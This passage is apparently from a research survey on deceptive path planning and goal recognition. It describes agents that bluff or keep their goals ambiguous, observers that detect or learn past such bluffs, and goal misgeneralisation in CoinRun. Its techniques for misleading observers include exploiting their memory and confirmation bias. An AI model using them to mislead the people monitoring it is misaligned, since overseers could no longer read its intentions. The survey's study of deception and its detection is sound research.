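Going to a false goal first makes the route 74% longer than the shortest one. The last method makes it only 15% longer and keeps the observer from settling on the true goal for just as long. Even the shortest routes were deceptive at the halfway point in 40% of the problems, so an observer who has not identified the goal by then has little reason to suspect that the agent is misleading them on purpose.

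Visiting the false goal also relies on a weakness in the formula. If the agent on the two-goal grid goes all the way to B and then north to A, the trip takes 15 steps. When the agent has left B and reached (6,-2), the formula still gives B a probability of 0.98. A person who knew that the agent stops at its goal would rule out B immediately. Masters and Sardina expected this difference between human and automated observers, but tested only automated ones.

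### Agents that use Q-functions

These methods for choosing routes need a map and deterministic moves. Liu and colleagues wanted a method that needs only a Q-function for each candidate goal. They compared an honest agent with two deceptive ones.

The ambiguous agent considers only actions that bring it closer to its true goal and picks the one that leaves the observer's posterior with the highest entropy. (The sign in the printed formula would select the lowest entropy, but the text makes the intention clear.) On the two-goal grid, this agent goes east six times and then north. With more than two goals, it stops trying to keep a false goal plausible once its next step would lead away from that goal. Without this rule, the agent zigzagged on one of the maps, trying to keep every destination equally likely.

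The irrational agent tries to make its movements look senseless for every goal. It gives each action a score:

(1 − α) × Q-value for the true goal, rescaled to between 0 and 1 + α × (1 + the smallest D(G))

D(G) is the sum of Q-differences for goal G, including the action under consideration. The smallest D(G) is large only if the movements are poor for every goal. On the two-goal grid, a first step east scores 1 for any α. A first step west scores 0.9 with α = 0.3 and 1.5 with α = 0.5, so the agent with α = 0.5 moves away from both goals. On a grid without edges, it would keep going west forever, because the same comparison repeats at every square. Liu and colleagues used bounded maps with different rewards, but even there the agent with α = 0.3 went into a far corner on one map and lingered.

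Steps west leave the posterior at 0.5, so they confuse a naive observer no more than steps east do, and steps east carry no extra penalty.

Liu and colleagues tested the agents on 40 path-planning layouts and 10 maps from the game Pacman. The path-planning layouts used five types of map, from an empty 49-by-49 grid to a 100-by-100 map of rooms and corridors, with three or five candidate goals. For path planning, they computed the Q-values by value iteration, which works backwards from the goals using the known rules of the map. Only the Pacman agents learned their Q-values from experience.

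A separate naive recogniser estimated each agent's goal at nine points along its path. The researchers then subtracted the probability of the true goal from that of the most likely false goal. They call this difference the simulation value, and it is the same measure as the lead in the grid table.

| Agent | Mean simulation value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | 0.17 |
| Ambiguous | −0.16 | 0.18 |
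| Irrational, α = 0.3 | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| Irrational, stronger setting | −0.009 | 0.21 |

The paper gives the stronger setting as α = 0.5 in the design and the discussion of path costs, but as 0.6 in the statistical results.

All four values are negative, so the true goal was ahead on average for every agent. The deceptive agents reduced the true goal's lead, and the strongest one almost eliminated it. They hid their goals more than they bluffed, as Liu and colleagues intended. The evidence is weakest for the ambiguous agent, whose difference from the honest agent had a p-value of 0.04. That would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

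The irrational agents also needed longer paths than the ambiguous one. With α = 0.5, some paths were more than four times as long as the honest agent's. This complicates the comparison, because the measurements were taken at fixed percentages of each agent's own path. Suppose an agent on the two-goal grid walks ten steps west and ten back before taking the hiding walk. B's average lead rises from −0.30 to −0.09, only because the three revealing steps are now three of 29 instead of three of 9. The observer never favours B, and still identifies the goal when the agent is three steps from A. This effect may explain some of the irrational agents' advantage.

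### People who expected a trick

Liu and colleagues also showed the path-planning runs to 69 people recruited online, after telling them that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each participant saw 38 randomly chosen examples, which showed 25%, 50% or 75% of a path, and estimated how likely each destination was. There were 480 possible examples, so each received only five or six judgements on average.

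At 25% of the path, participants' accuracy was close to chance even for the honest agent, so deception cannot be the main explanation. Overall, people were less accurate than the naive recogniser, even with honest agents. For the deceptive agents, people's average estimates still favoured a false goal at 75% of the path, whereas the recogniser favoured the true goal by then. With three candidate goals, people identified the ambiguous agent's goal more often than the honest agent's at this point, but by less than 3 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues attributed to noise.

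Early in the run, the warned observers rated a false goal above the true one on average even when the agent was honest, which the naive recogniser never did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the warning led people to expect a bluff and discount the goal the agent seemed to be heading for.

The measure itself may also have contributed, because it compares the true goal with whichever false goal was rated most likely. If it is calculated separately for each answer, pure guessing can look like successful deception. For example, if three people guess at random among three goals, and each is certain of a different one, the person who is right scores −1 and the other two score +1, so the average is 0.33. A comparison with people who had received no warning would help to separate these explanations, but the study had no such group.

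### When misleading movement backfires

An agent that learns its Q-values by trial and error may be bad at deception. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that Liu and colleagues' ambiguous agent did poorly when it learned without a model of its environment. Its Q-values come from honest agents, one trained for each goal, which mostly follow direct routes. A deceptive route goes through places that none of them visited often, so the Q-values there are unreliable.

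Lewis and Miller trained the stand-ins on the deceptive routes instead. On the same 40 layouts, their agent reached the goal at 1.1 times the cost of the best honest route, compared with 1.6 times for the earlier method. (The paper's account of training gives about four times for the earlier method.) Both methods kept the probability of the true goal lower on average than an honest agent did, with no significant difference between them. However, the earlier method took significantly more steps after its last deceptive point, which gave an observer more time to respond.

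In a second environment, where agents could move in any direction, the earlier method looked the most deceptive near the end of its runs because its agents sometimes failed to reach their goal. A low posterior probability for the true goal can mean either that the agent is misleading the observer well or that it is lost.

Lewis and Miller also tested an observer that acts on its estimate. A simulated pirate estimates the agent's goal, heads for the likeliest one, and tries to capture the agent there. The pirate and the agent take one step at a time and start in random places. These are the capture rates over ten trials on each of the 40 layouts:

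| Agent | Captured |
|---|---|
| Lewis and Miller's agent | 54.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' ambiguous agent, with Q-values from value iteration | 57.1% |
| Honest agent | 64.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' ambiguous agent, without a model | 79.5% |

Good deception prevented about one capture per ten runs, but poor deception was worse than none. Lewis and Miller had expected a larger benefit, and they found two ways that misleading steps made things worse.

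Some steps lowered the probability of the true goal without changing which goal was most likely. On the two-goal grid, an agent at (3,2) could step south, which would lower the posterior for A from 0.98 to 0.88 and add two steps to its walk. The pirate would still keep heading for A. Such steps were common near the end of a run, when the pirate was already confident.

Other steps did make a false goal seem most likely, but that goal was on the pirate's way to the true one. If the pirate starts well south of B, every step it takes north towards B also brings it closer to A, so the agent gains nothing from changing the pirate's estimate. To avoid this mistake, the agent would have to take the pirate's position into account, which neither method does.

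### Robots that bluff people

Robotics researchers have also measured how people respond to bluffs. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014) built a mathematical model of the paths that people would choose for a deceptive robot. The model reverses the aim of the legibility work described earlier by choosing a path that keeps the probability of the true goal low. The longer version, *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), reports seven user studies.

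In the first, six novices and a professional animator drew deceptive paths for a disc that had to reach one of several marked goals on a screen. In the main scenarios, 67% of the novices' paths exaggerated the movement towards a false goal, and another 7% went to the false goal before turning to the true one. Only 5% kept the goal ambiguous for as long as possible, and 14% switched back and forth between the goals.

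Another study compared these strategies by showing 313 people part of a path and asking where the disc was going. Exaggeration misled the most people, as the model had predicted, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The model predicted even odds for the ambiguous path, which went straight up the middle, but surprisingly many people were very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other. An agent that tries only to hide its goal may therefore still make some people confident in the wrong one.

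These results need not conflict with Masters and Sardina's finding that heading for a false goal is less efficient and doesn't delay discovery to a later point on the path. The two studies measured different things. Dragan and colleagues counted how many people were wrong partway along a path, and on that measure a bluff should do better than a tie, as it does on the two-goal grid.

People can also hold on to a false estimate after the evidence turns against it. In a study with a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles, the reasoning of people who were misled was much like the formula's calculation. One wrote that the early movement "seemed like an inefficient motion" if the robot was reaching for the other bottle. When the arm then moved towards the other bottle, some explained this away as the robot adjusting its angle to grasp the first one. The formula cannot discount movement in this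 way, because it gives full weight to each step back towards the true goal.

People did not always recognise a bluff, even after they had seen the whole movement. Twelve people played a game in which they tried to grab the right bottle before the robot did. Seven thought the robot had misled them intentionally, three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons, and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. After the bluff, people rated the robot higher as an adversary and lower on trustworthiness, but 12 people are too few to estimate the size of either change.

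The bluff also became less effective with repetition. In the last study, 51 people judged the goal halfway through each of six runs and then saw where the disc went. On the first run, everyone was wrong if the disc exaggerated, and about 40% were wrong if it was ambiguous. By the sixth run, the ambiguous disc misled significantly more people than the exaggerating one. When there are only two goals, anyone who notices that an agent always bluffs can tell that its real goal is the one it doesn't seem to be heading for.

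A third version of the disc bluffed on the first run and then chose at random between bluffing and showing its true goal clearly. Over the six runs, it misled more people than either of the other versions. It happened to bluff in four of the six, which probably helped. Dragan and colleagues expected its advantage over ambiguity to disappear over many more runs, as people learned that its movements were no guide to its goal. Programs may adapt similarly. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies deception against an observer that learns.

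## Can an observer notice misleading movement or learn to see past it?

A naive observer ignores detours because the sum of Q-differences telescopes. If an agent on the two-goal grid walks six steps east, two south and two back north, the observer gives A a probability of 0.5 at (6,0), just as if the agent had gone straight there.

### Measuring the detour

The observer can notice the detour from totals it has already computed, because D(G), its total for each goal, includes the wasted steps. The smallest D(G) is the excess, which is how much longer the path is than the shortest route to the goal that best explains it. After the southward detour, the agent has taken 10 steps and is 3 steps from either goal. Its whole walk will take at least 13 steps instead of 9, so the excess is 4.

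Masters and Sardina (*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, 2019) use a ratio instead of a difference. For each goal, they divide the length of the shortest route from the start by the length of the shortest route that includes the observed steps. The largest of these ratios is the rationality measure. It is 1 if the path is efficient for at least one goal, and 9/13, or 0.69, after the detour. Four wasted steps on a 100-step journey would lower it only to 0.96.

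Their cooking example shows why the observer should use the best-fitting goal. The possible goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup. Peeling potatoes wastes time if the cook is making fried eggs, but makes sense if the cook is making boiled potatoes. Heating the oven helps with none of the three, so an observer can call it wasteful without knowing what the cook is making.

The table follows an agent that goes six steps east, two south and five north to A. The last column uses an adjusted formula, explained below.

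| Steps taken | Square | Excess cost | Rationality measure | Posterior for A, β = 1 | Posterior for A, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (6,0) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | (6,-2) | 0 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 9 | (6,-1) | 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 10 | (6,0) | 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 11 | (6,1) | 4 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 12 | (6,2) | 4 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The excess is 0 at (6,-2), where the bluff is most convincing, because the agent's path so far fits an efficient walk to B. It rises only when the agent turns back. An agent that bluffs by going one step south and then six east keeps B ahead for seven steps with no excess. The test therefore exposes a bluff only as it ends, and even then it doesn't identify the goal, because the excess at (6,0) is 4 whether the agent is going to A or to B.

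It also doesn't identify the reason for the detour. Masters and Sardina suggest that the agent may be deceptive, may be irrational, or may have costs that the observer didn't anticipate. An excess of 4 is more suspicious if honest agents rarely make mistakes. If 12% of an honest agent's steps are mistakes, which is what β = 1 implies at the start of the grid, about a third of honest agents will make at least two mistakes in ten steps. If only 0.25% are mistakes, as with β = 3, about 3 in 10,000 will. Masters and Sardina suggest keeping an agent's rationality measure from one problem to the next, which would give the observer some idea of what is normal for that agent. A very low value could prompt closer surveillance, perhaps by a person.

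This test easily catches an agent that wanders senselessly, like the irrational agent of Liu and colleagues. Ten steps west and ten back on the grid would give it an excess of 20. The test can't catch an agent that hides its goal by taking all its east steps first, because its excess is 0 throughout. That route might look suspicious, since it is only one of the 84 shortest walks to A, but an observer can't tell from one run whether the agent is hiding its goal or habitually goes east first.

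### Lowering the observer's confidence

Masters and Sardina proved that Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula makes an observer more sure of its answer as an agent behaves more erratically, though one might expect the opposite. If an agent wastes the same amount of effort for every goal, the formula raises the probability of the leading goal. On the two-goal grid with β = 1, the probability of A is 0.81 after the agent steps north once. If the agent then steps west and back east, the probability rises to 0.87.

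The cause is the form 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), in which a cost common to all goals doesn't cancel. Using a plain exponential stops the rise but leaves the probability constant however much the agent wanders. Masters and Sardina therefore also make β depend on the rationality measure:

β = (rationality measure)^γ

The constant γ sets how quickly confidence falls, and it is 2 in the examples. In one, an agent sets off efficiently towards one of three goals and then walks in loops. The first time it reaches the square where the loops begin, the adjusted formula gives the leading goal a probability of 0.98. On the next visit it gives 0.58, and after repeated looping 0.34, which is almost an even split among the three goals. In the other example, the agent zigzags. At one point on the path, the older formula with β = 1 gives one goal a probability of 0.98, and at a later point it gives another goal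 more than 0.99. The adjusted formula gives them 0.63 and 0.60 at the same points.

The adjusted formula never changes the order of the goals, so it doesn't improve the observer's best guess. Against the bluff in the table, the adjustment comes too late to help. At (6,-2), the observer is wrong but still fully confident, because nothing looks inefficient yet. At (6,1), it is right, but the adjustment lowers its probability for A from 0.88 to 0.72. Its confidence does not recover, because later good steps can't undo the excess. An agent that wanders for a while and then heads straight for A looks as unreliable at the end as it did in the middle. Masters and Sardina leave this problem to future work.

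Observers of people may also have other evidence, such as gaze. Le and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze*, combined players' actions with where they looked. They tested their models on 30 people playing a navigation game and 40 playing the board game Ticket to Ride. One of the models, which also allowed for deceptive gaze, gave promising results compared with the best earlier method in both games.

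### An observer with human memory and attention

An observer who remembers the route can be misled even more than the naive observer, who forgets it. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) set out to predict which goal a human-like observer would think the agent has, whether or not the observer is right. A deceptive agent could use such predictions to plan its route.

In their model, the observer's belief after one observation becomes its prior for the next. This is ordinary Bayesian practice, and it gives the same answer as before if each new step counts only once. However, their formula multiplies the carried-over belief by the evidence from the whole remembered path, so it counts the early steps again at every later observation. Suppose an agent on the two-goal grid with β = 1 reaches A by going one step south, six east and four north. The naive observer then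 gives A a probability of 0.998, while an observer that counts the early steps repeatedly gives it 0.12.

Masters and colleagues then add confirmation bias by letting β depend on how well the latest movement fits the goal that the observer already favours. If the movement is efficient for that goal, β is 1. If it wastes some cost w, β is exp(−w). Once the observer favours B on the two-goal grid, a step back towards A therefore has a β of only 0.135. Suppose the agent goes six east, two south and five north. With a fixed β of 1, the observer who counts early steps repeatedly still ends up giving A 0.98. With confirmation bias, it gives B between 0.95 and 0.99 while the agent is standing on A. (The exact value depends on which goal the observer favours when they are tied at (6,0).)

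Masters and colleagues give an example in which an agent zigzags between two false goals before reaching the true one. On arrival, a standard formula with β = 0.1 ranks the true goal first, with a probability of 0.49, while their extended model gives one of the false goals 0.96. They conclude that a false belief can persist inside the radius where the true goal is normally certain to be the most probable. This conclusion concerns what an observer might believe, as the evidence from the movements still favours the true goal there.

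Their model also assumes that when several events happen at once, the observer stores only one, chosen by multiplying how noticeable each event is by how well it fits an efficient path to a known goal. An agent can exploit this by creating a false trail alongside its real one, perhaps with the help of a noisy accomplice. If the false trail makes more sense than the real one, the observer remembers the false trail and judges later events against it. An event looks irrelevant if it points to a goal that isn't on the observer's list of possible goals. Masters and colleagues connect this with magicians' reluctance to repeat a trick or say how it will end.

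The observer's memory of each observation also fades, losing a fixed proportion of its strength at every step until the observation is forgotten, usually with the oldest going first. The observer then measures costs from the first square it remembers instead of the real start, which sometimes helps. Suppose an agent on the two-goal grid has bluffed as far as (6,-2) and come back to (6,0), and the observer has forgotten everything before (6,-2). With an otherwise standard formula and β = 1, the two steps north give A a probability of 0.98, whereas a full record of the walk gives 0.5. But the forgetful observer also finds an excess of 0, so it has no sign that the agent bluffed.

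Masters and colleagues supported the model with worked examples and established psychology, but did not test its predictions on people. They cite an earlier experiment in which people ruled out goals too quickly, committed to one too soon and kept believing in it after the probabilities no longer favoured it. The people who explained away a robot arm's late turn towards the other bottle behaved similarly. The model may therefore be a reasonable guide to the mistakes people make, but its exact numbers depend on formulas that the researchers chose for simplicity.

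### What suspicion costs

An observer could instead assume from the beginning that some agents bluff. Suppose that A and B are equally likely and every step goes towards one or the other. An honest agent steps towards its own goal with probability 0.9, and a bluffer steps towards the other goal with probability 0.9. If a share f of agents bluff, the chance that an agent bound for B steps towards B is

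0.9(1 − f) + 0.1f

For an agent bound for A, the chance is 0.1(1 − f) + 0.9f. The chances for the two agents add up to 1, so the chance for the agent bound for B is also the posterior for B after one step towards B.

| Share of agents that bluff | Posterior for B after one step towards B | After three steps towards B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| A fifth | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.50 |

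The last column assumes that an agent bluffs either for the whole run or not at all. If a fifth of agents bluff, the posterior for B can't rise above 0.80 while the agent keeps moving towards B. Further steps make the agent's apparent goal clearer, but they don't show whether it is bluffing. If half of agents bluff, the movement contains no information about the goal.

Allowing for bluffing makes an observer less certain even when the agent is honest. If no agents bluff, an observer who assumes that a fifth of them do will be 80% sure of the agent's goal after three steps, when it could have been 99.9% sure. The warned participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment may have made a similar allowance.

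It is hard to know in advance what share of agents to assume are bluffing, and that share may change in response to what observers do. Bluffing is worthwhile when observers trust every step, but when half of agents bluff, a bluff takes extra steps and misleads nobody who knows the share. *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (2025) therefore treats the problem as a game, in which the agent doesn't know how the observer draws its conclusions and the observer has to allow for deception. It points out that false signals in computer networks can take little effort to send, whereas a moving agent has to make extra movements to deceive.

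### Learning from earlier runs

An observer who meets the same agent repeatedly can replace some of these assumptions with experience. Savas and colleagues note that an observer usually starts with equal priors if it meets the agent only once, but can base them on past data if it meets the agent again. The observer can also learn whether an agent bluffs. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a particular agent always bluffs, then sees the agent step first towards B and later learns that its goal was A. The probability that the agent is a bluffer rises to 0.69, and after another run like this to 0.95. After that, if the agent's first step is towards B, the probability that its goal is A is 0.86.

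Cao and colleagues tested a neural recogniser, an observer that learns less explicitly. It received the agent's positions for the first 40–60% of each path and gave a probability to each of five candidate goals. Afterwards, it saw the complete path and learned the true goal. The researchers ran each experiment 100 times with different random seeds. Each run lasted 400 episodes, on maps of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 squares.

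The recogniser had seen only efficient paths before the experiment, so Liu and colleagues' ambiguous agent misled it quite well at first. But that agent mostly repeated the same kind of route, and the recogniser gradually learned to associate the route with the goal. It also learned to infer the goal of Lewis and Miller's agent, and by the last episode it identified both agents' true goals early in their paths.

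Adapting was not always enough to prevent this. One agent changed its behaviour after every episode in response to the recogniser's latest answer, but by the next episode the recogniser had learned something new. Another agent also took account of how the recogniser was changing. It kept the probability of its true goal lower than the other agents did throughout the 400 episodes, and kept the recogniser uncertain for more of each path. Its routes became more varied and were slightly longer.

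Cao and colleagues also used the recognisers to guide the pirate in a chase like Lewis and Miller's. They compared recognisers with 50, 200 and 400 episodes of experience. With more experienced recognisers, the pirate captured every agent more often, but the capture rate rose much more slowly for the agent that anticipated the recogniser's learning.

As with a habit, an observer can learn to read a fixed strategy only if it produces different movements for different goals. If an agent on the two-goal grid always goes six steps east first, and its goal is A as often as B, then even after 400 labelled runs the observer can only guess the goal until the agent turns.

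If the goal is always A, the observer can simply learn to answer A. This complicates Cao and colleagues' result, because they say in one passage that the true goal is drawn at random at the beginning of each episode, but in another that a pair of start and goal is drawn at the beginning of the experiment. If the goal stayed the same for all 400 episodes, the recogniser could have improved partly by remembering the last answer, without learning much about deceptive movement.

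Being told the true goal after every run is also a strong assumption. Someone who follows a cash truck to its destination learns its goal, but an observer whose view ends halfway does not, and neither does a guard who stops an intruder before it arrives. An observer that isn't told the true goal might learn from its own guesses instead, which could make its mistakes worse. If an agent bound for A bluffs and then goes out of sight at (6,-2), the observer will record another visit to B and expect B more strongly next time. The agent in this study also had generous information, since it received the recogniser's probabilities after each episode.

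### When the observer can block the way

An observer who has to act needs to consider how serious each mistake would be, as well as which goal is more likely. Suppose a guard on the two-goal grid can put up one barrier to delay an agent. A barrier near A adds ten steps to any route to A, and one near B adds two steps to any route to B. The guard sees the agent take one step towards B. If no agents bluff, the probability that the goal is A is 0.10. A barrier near A then adds 1.0 steps on average and one near B adds 1.8, so the guard should put the barrier near B. If a fifth of agents bluff, the probability of A is 0.26, and the averages are 2.6 steps for a barrier near A and 1.48 for one near B. The guard should then put the barrier near A, even though B is still much more likely to be the goal.

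Suttle and colleagues studied this kind of decision from the agent's side, using two grid maps. A naive observer could place one obstacle at any of several marked points. Based on its current beliefs about the goal, the observer chose the point that would add most to the agent's expected travel cost. The agent knew this and could plan its path accordingly.

The agent could have one of two aims. The first was to keep the observer's beliefs such that even the obstacle that looked best to the observer would be expected to hinder the agent only a little. The second was to lead the observer to choose an obstacle that would do little to hinder the agent on the way to its true goal. In the guard example with no bluffers, stepping towards B achieves the second aim, because the guard blocks B and leaves the route to A open.

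Suttle and colleagues compared these agents with two kinds that ignored possible obstacles. One kind exaggerated its movement towards a false goal, and the other kept its goal ambiguous. They also included a cautious agent that planned for the worst obstacle the observer could place at any time, whatever the observer believed. In each test, the agent followed its plan until the observer placed an obstacle, then took the shortest remaining route.

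The timing of the obstacle mattered a great deal. Each map had a period, which the researchers call the critical deception window, when small changes in the agent's position greatly affected the observer's beliefs and an obstacle greatly affected how far the agent had to travel. This window lasted from step 1 to step 5 on one map and from step 19 to step 30 on the other. During it, the agents that planned around the observer's choice usually had shorter total paths than those that ignored obstacles, and did at least as well as the cautious agent. But on the map with the later window, the ordinary ambiguous agent outperformed them after step 26.

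Outside the window, the results were mixed. On the map with the early window, the agents that ignored obstacles did better because they wasted less effort on deception that no longer affected the outcome. On the other map, the agents that ignored obstacles made detours to confuse the observer about goals it could not obstruct. An observer that can act may therefore benefit from a threat it never carries out, if the agent takes a longer route to protect itself. These findings come from only two maps, both with a naive observer.

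## Does the place an agent heads for reveal the goal it learned?

Once an agent stops at A, an observer knows where it was going but may still not know which goal it learned in training. In the opening section's example, the charging pad always stood at A, so the agent could have learned "reach the pad" or "reach the north-east spot".

### The coin by the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to collect a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent always started at the left end of the level, and the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. Collecting the coin ended the run and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agents learned to reach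 the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The competence distinguishes it from an ordinary failure. If the agents had started falling into pits when the coin moved, the natural conclusion would have been that they had lost their skills.

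*CoinRun* repeats the experiment with the same amount of training. With the coin moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

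The agent could also have learned to go to the wall, since the wall was at the right-hand end in training. The original researchers tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept moving right.

However, these agents also have a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. Although the reward was for the coin and the policy moved right, the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An observer who infers a goal from the agent's movements is inferring the policy's goal, which may differ from the critic's.

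### What more of the same runs can add

While the pad stands at A, the goals "reach the pad" and "reach the north-east spot" give every step the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the training runs cannot distinguish them. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.9 for the pad still has 0.9 after a thousand runs. Those runs are strong evidence against other goals, such as reaching B.

After a thousand training runs, the probability of "reach the pad" is still at its prior of 0.9. Now suppose somebody moves the pad to B, and the agent steps north. With β = 1, the probability falls to 0.55. A second step north lowers it to 0.14, and a third to 0.02.

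A changed run is much less informative if the observer records only whether the agent succeeded. In *CoinRun*, an agent that the company's proprietary algorithm had redirected towards the coin collected it in only 71.70% of levels. If a coin-seeker succeeds at that rate, and an agent that simply goes right succeeds in 55.50% of levels, then with equal priors one success raises the probability of "reach the coin" only to 0.56, and one failure lowers it only to 0.39. The route is far more informative, because a coin-seeker might well die on the way to the coin but would hardly ever pass the coin and then jump against a wall.

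Each change also separates only some of the possible goals. If the pad is yellow, moving it to B does not distinguish "reach the pad" from "reach something yellow". The permeable wall was useful because somebody had considered the wall as a possible goal. Leaving a goal off the observer's list causes the same problem here as it does when inferring goals from destinations.

### How much variety training needs

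Agents can learn the intended goal if training includes enough levels where pursuing other goals fails. In the original CoinRun study, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the basic finding, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

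These percentages vary by task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly on the right one. They varied the share of such levels in three small grid games. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and in a game of collecting keys to open chests, agents learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

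They also proved that a small share may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then has an average score at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it can stop at this one.

It takes far fewer of these levels to show an observer which goal the agent learned than to correct the agent in training. If the two goals can be told apart in 1% of levels, an observer who watches a thousand training runs can expect to see about ten such levels. These could be enough to show that the agent is heading for the corner, even though they were too rare to correct it. The observer learns nothing about which goal the agent has only if the two goals coincide in all thousand runs.

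Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For an agent that always goes to the corner, those are levels with the cheese somewhere else, so it practises on them more often. In the corner maze, all these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, which was too few for ordinary training. The strongest method still worked in all three games when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But it used the exact best score for every level, which would rarely be available in practice. When it estimated that score from earlier attempts instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

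### Predicting the goal from the training history

When two goals explain the observed runs equally well, the observer's answer depends on the prior. The observer can base that prior on what similar agents learned from similar training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal throughout. The other 96 trained on a first goal and then a second, which was sometimes the same object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

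The agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, although training had not taught them how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depended on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time.

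Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. The earlier CoinRun researchers had found the opposite in a different maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Both groups used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, so a prior based on one set of agents could be wrong for another even if the networks are similar.

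Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the current goal's features only until their sum is high enough.

In a simplified example, training stops when the values of a goal's features total 4, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it already has a value of 2 because it is red. Training adds the missing 2 by raising red to 3 and ring to 1. The red ring now has a value of 4, but the red cross has a value of 5. An observer who knew only about the latest stage of training would wrongly expect the agent to prefer the red ring.

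The full model also allows for some features to be easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature to affect another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version based only on the last stage fitted less well. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less overall than the example might suggest. The study covers one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

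### Different rewards for the same walks

Even when an observer knows that an agent is going to A for its own sake, the agent's reward can remain ambiguous because of the degeneracy described in the opening section. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a reward partially identifiable if several versions of it fit even unlimited data equally well. They describe which changes to a reward leave a given kind of data unchanged.

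One such change is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, with 0 for states where the run ends. If R is the original reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 on the two-goal grid. Let Φ be minus the number of steps to A. A first step north takes the agent from nine steps away to eight, so its new reward is −1 − 8 + 9 = 0. A step south has a new reward of −1 − 10 + 9 = −2. The original agent loses 1 for every step until it arrives, whereas this one loses 2 for every step in the wrong direction and nothing for the rest. Over a complete walk from the start to A, the potentials cancel except at the two ends, which adds 9 to the total whatever the route. The best walks are therefore the same under both rewards.

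*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward, like the zero reward in the opening section, can explain any walk under some models of behaviour but not others. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an agent spreads its choices over actions according to how good they are, a constant reward cannot explain a strong preference for some actions. The same reasoning applies to the softmax observer from earlier sections. With zero reward, each step has a probability of 1/4, so any particular nine-step walk has a probability of about 1 in 262,000. With β = 1 and A as the goal, the walk that goes three steps north and then six east has a probability of about 1 in 90. Observing that walk once multiplies the odds of A over zero reward by about 2,900. But this conclusion depends on assuming that an agent with no reward to pursue would move at random.

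Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity that remains after seeing the data with the ambiguity that is acceptable for a particular use. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer for that use, an observer doesn't need to choose between them. Both rewards in the shaping example predict the same best walks on the present grid, so either is good enough for predicting those walks.

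The two rewards can give different predictions if the controls change. Suppose the observer defines the new reward by the buttons the agent presses. On squares south-west of A, pressing north or east earns 0, and pressing south or west earns −2. Somebody then swaps the wires for north and south. An agent with the original reward would press south three times to move north and reach A as before. An agent with the button reward would get −6 for those three presses, so it would do better never to reach A.

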